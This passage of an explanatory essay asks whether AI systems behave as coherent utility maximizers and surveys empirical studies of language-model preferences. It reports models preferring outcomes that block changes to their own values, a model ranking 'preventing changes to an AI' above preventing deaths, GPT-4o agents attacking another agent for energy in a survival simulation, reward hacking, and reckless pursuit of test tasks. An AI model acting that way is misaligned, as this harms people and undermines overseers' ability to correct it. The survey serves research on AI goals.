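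Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices, such as whether to accept the egg, depend on what it refused earlier. After many refusals, the agent may look more and more like one that ranks all its options. Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an agent behaves, not how it decides.

Preferential gaps could be useful for safety. A machine that is exactly indifferent between staying on and being switched off would resist shutdown if resisting gained it one extra digit of pi. A machine with a preferential gap between the two might not resist, because one extra digit may not be enough to make it prefer staying on.

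### Why an advanced system might stay exploitable

Another of Bales's reasons for rejecting the coherence argument is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity, the axiom that some small enough risk is always worth taking. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and still pay a penny to avoid a 0.001% chance. The agent gets a little safety for its penny each time, so it does not suffer a guaranteed loss, even if its choices may look foolish.

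He also doubts that competition removes every exploitable preference. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like the fruit trader's. Suppose a board's three members rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Different majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

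One reason may be that circular preferences do little harm in practice. To exploit them, somebody has to know about them and have the right goods to trade. A swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying, which can also work on an agent with consistent preferences.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers could use the same effort to improve the system in other ways, and finding the best choice may take too much computation if the agent describes the world in detail. The agent might also prefer not to build a consistent successor. Suppose the fruit trader builds one that prefers carrots to bananas, bananas to apples and therefore carrots to apples. The successor would pay to swap an apple for a carrot, but its builder prefers the apple and would think the successor was paying for a worse fruit.

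Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation probably pushes AI systems some way towards acting like maximizers, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. AI Impacts likewise finds some pressure towards coherence but no proof that advanced systems must be coherent. Tarsney, whose theorems assume maximizers, also doubts that optimization must produce them.

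Even if the coherence argument succeeded, we could predict little from it, because Dewey's construction can fit a utility function to any behaviour. A perfectly coherent agent might have only one modest goal, such as getting a cup of tea.

### Can anything maximize a utility function strictly?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a strict maximizer could not cope with the real world at all, because it would have too many possible steps to evaluate. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives

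$$30^{60}\approx 4\times10^{88}$$

possible sequences. For a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number is 10²⁰⁰⁰, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd allows the whole universe since the Big Bang.

Outside games and texts, there isn't a fixed list of what could happen next. A paperclip maximizer trying to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and much else. It would also have to work out how its remedies affect one another. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but adds a risk of rust.

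This difficulty is known as the frame problem. In Heylighen's view, living things avoid it because they have many values, such as fear and taste, that draw their attention to what matters before they plan. Language models avoid it by going straight to the next steps that seem plausible given human writing, and they absorb ordinary human values along with human knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. A developer who forced a model to serve one overriding goal would remove this guidance and bring the frame problem back.

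This is a good argument against a perfect maximizer but a weak one against an approximate maximizer. Chess programs pursue a single goal and play far better than any person, although they use rules of thumb to choose which moves to consider and examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Heylighen objects that such shortcuts tend to work only for one kind of problem. But by his own account, language models have learned to pick out what is relevant across a huge range of subjects, and a system might use that skill to serve one goal. A paperclip maximizer could also do great harm by dealing with only the few obstacles that mattered most.

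### Why the training objective need not become the system's goal

A developer trains a system by adjusting its internal settings to improve its score on some objective. It is natural to assume that the finished system satisfies that objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this assumption is false in all realistic cases. Let $\mathcal L(f)$ be the average loss of a system $f$ over all the situations it will meet in use, with a lower loss meaning better performance. If $\hat f$ is the trained system and $f^*$ is the best possible one, then

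$$\mathcal L(\hat f)-\mathcal L(f^*)=\text{optimization error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{approximation error}.$$

None of these errors can be negative, so the system is as good as possible only if all three are zero:

- Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings, sometimes on purpose.
- Estimation error arises because the developer has only a sample of the situations the system will meet.
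- Approximation error arises because a system of limited size can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly.

Estimation error matters most for the system's goals, because many rules can fit the same sample. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognize insects from natural photographs. Most of the insects sit on leaves, so the model partly learns to detect leaves and may fail when an insect appears somewhere else.

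The same thing can happen with goals. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new surroundings.

These failures differ from failures where the developer chooses a bad objective. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent earned reward for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. That agent did what its objective rewarded, while the key collector followed a rule that had only correlated with reward in training.

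The objective can also shift during training. A recommendation system changes what its users like, which changes the data for the next round of training. The developer may therefore be training the system towards a target that the system itself changes.

Maier and colleagues also argue that increasingly strong optimization would eventually lead to loss of control over general-purpose AI, and that developers need to limit it. The equation does not establish this, because an error can be above zero and still be tiny, and mislabelling a beetle does not mean a model has acquired a goal of its own. These errors also make training less likely to produce a perfect maximizer of anything.

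Thorstad expects wrong goals to become less common as systems train in more varied surroundings. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed. It replied that this would be "an inefficient and suboptimal strategy". The answer shows that GPT-4o understood the game, but the key collector's problem was what it had learned to value. Researchers have to study many of a language model's choices to find out what it has learned to value.

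### Do language models have consistent preferences?

The largest early study was by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B", and the team presented each pair in both orders. The team then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome $x$ had an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

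$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve is below $z$. If $x$ has an average utility of 2, $y$ has an average of 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The probability of circular preferences among three outcomes was below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. More capable models also gave gambles values closer to the average utility of their possible results, which is the value expected utility theory requires.

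Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means to an end. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good ending. Larger models valued each starting point more closely in line with the endings it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the team used unrealistic probabilities, so the models were not simply giving each starting point a fixed value.

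Other results fit a maximizer less well. In one test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, whereas a strict maximizer would always name it.

The models' treatment of time is also hard to reconcile with a fixed utility function. The team offered them a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of $n$ months divides the value of a benefit by about $1+kn$ for some constant $k$. If $k=0.1$, an agent would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, because the later sum is worth only about $680 to it now. But it would choose $1,500 in six years over $1,000 in five, because these are worth about $183 and $143 to it now. Five years later, it would face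 the first choice again and take the $1,000 instead. An agent with a constant discount factor would never reverse its choice like this.

Some of the preferences were worrying. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models chose against outcomes in which their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that they resist such changes. Larger models also tended to choose against outcomes that gave AI coercive power. In another experiment, the team changed a model's preferences by training it to match a simulated assembly of citizens, so developers could still change whatever utility function the model had.

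### The same model in different settings

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held when they translated or rephrased the questions. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested what happens when the model is doing a different task. They asked five models about every pair of 50 outcomes, 20 times in each of five settings. In one, the model got only the question. In the others, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

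| Comparison between settings | Average over five models |
|---|---|
| Correlation between rankings of all 50 outcomes | 0.96 |
| Outcomes that changed rank significantly between at least two settings | 60.8% |
| Largest exchange rate between two outcomes, divided by the smallest (median pair) | 2.47 |

The broad order of preferences hardly changed between settings. For example, saving lives ranked above receiving money, and money ranked above debt. Preferences among similar outcomes were much less stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and none in the other settings. Of the five models, it was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive.

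The exchange rates need some care because they are ratios of utilities, which depend on where zero is set. Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero, which is reasonable, but any outcome with a utility near zero will then have very unstable exchange rates. The median is therefore more informative than the most extreme cases, in which rates changed more than 38-fold.

A model may also answer differently because it expects the reader of a Reddit post to want a different answer. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the setting changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. Either way, the utilities from one setting are a poor guide to detailed choices in another. A single utility function could also depend on the setting, but with enough such additions it would fit any behaviour, as Dewey's does.

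Models can also be inconsistent when they judge what someone else wants. Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock. To be consistent, it should also estimate that $10 would make up for swapping the lamp for the clock. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested judgments like these and found that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. This is only indirect evidence about a model's own goals, but it matters for software agents that use such estimates to act on a person's behalf.

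Earlier research on language models' values also gave mixed results. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites one study in which models' apparent consistency depended strongly on how the researchers asked, and another in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from the ones their choices revealed.

### Preferences that do not motivate

A model that acts on a utility function should put more effort into outcomes it ranks higher. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers first asked each model to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of different animals or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing.

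The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task once for an outcome it ranked highly and once for an outcome it ranked low. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

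| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the work with the change |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to work hard, compared with no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs of entries, promising the models an outcome they preferred had an effect indistinguishable from chance on the quality of their work. The models could do better, since a plea to work hard clearly improved their work. They also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome could affect how well they worked.

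A maximizer that believed the promise would have tried harder for the outcome it valued more. The models may not have believed it, although harmful promises did affect them. Or their preferences may influence their choices and advice but not their effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The promise experiment is strong evidence that a ranking of outcomes does not fully explain what drives a model.

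### Consistent errors and random errors

An agent with the wrong goal should make errors that point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of language models are by splitting them into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

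The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each one at least 30 times. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more thought, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were less consistent, though about equally accurate. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

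Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results make it harder to see these models as precise maximizers, but an agent can have a fixed goal and still make random mistakes about how to achieve it. The pi machine might try a different faulty algorithm every day while its goal remained to compute digits of pi. The team also found that combining several answers made errors more consistent, so a larger system built from an erratic model could be steadier than the model itself.

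### Two agents and not enough energy

Other experiments test for instrumental goals such as survival. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and died when it ran out. It could share energy with other agents or kill them and take theirs. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but gave no goal.

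In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers ran it with both their standard prompt and one that described the situation as a game.

| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

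Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five models that never attacked, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials with the standard prompt and in every trial with the "game" prompt.

The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, and the averages in the paper also fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks probably fell from five out of six trials to one. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The difference is suggestive, but confirming it would take many more trials.

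If the effect of the wording is real, it is evidence against a fixed desire to survive, because the agent's energy and chances were the same under both prompts. GPT-4o may have been continuing the kind of story each prompt suggested. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on human text gives models habits that favour survival. In instrumental convergence, by contrast, an agent wants to survive because survival serves some other goal.

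In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when the route crossed deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. It isn't clear that the agents that refused put survival above the task, because an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had reason to avoid a route it could not survive. The agents that always complied made only about half as much progress on the poisoned route as on the safe one, which suggests that they died on the way.

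The models also differed in what they did when energy was plentiful. In a larger simulation, GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly stayed put once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. No single rule about how capable models gather resources fits both patterns.

### What a prompted goal can show

A goal given in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. If someone asks a model to make as much money as possible and it cheats its customers, this shows that the model can find such a plan and that its training did not stop it from carrying the plan out. It does not show that the model had the goal of making money beforehand or will have it in the next conversation. Good behaviour towards customers does not show that a model lacks harmful goals either, since it may only be following its instructions.

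This also limits what we can learn from GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad's other question, in which it refused to give people tumours in order to cure cancer faster. The refusal shows only how one older model responded when somebody described the harm and asked about it directly. During a long task, a model has to identify the harm without being told about it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that some of its models had pursued their test tasks recklessly.

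A better test for a fixed goal would vary the wording, the setting and the instructions while keeping the goal the same. It would check whether the model keeps working towards the same outcome, even when that means giving up something else it prefers. Trhlik and colleagues varied the setting, and Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences affect effort. In both cases, the models' preferences had less influence than a fixed utility function would. However, these tests used short tasks, so they might miss a goal that a model pursued only when it had a real opportunity to gain power.

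The system around a model can also have a more lasting goal than the model does. Tarsney describes language agents, in which a user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and updates it. If the software gives the model the same objective every hour for a year, the system may pursue it steadily, even though the model would have worked toward a different objective just as readily. Whether such a system would resemble the pi machine depends on how the model interprets the objective. If the model keeps interpreting "calculate as many digits as possible" as a request from people who also care about their electricity bill, the system will stop long before the pi machine.
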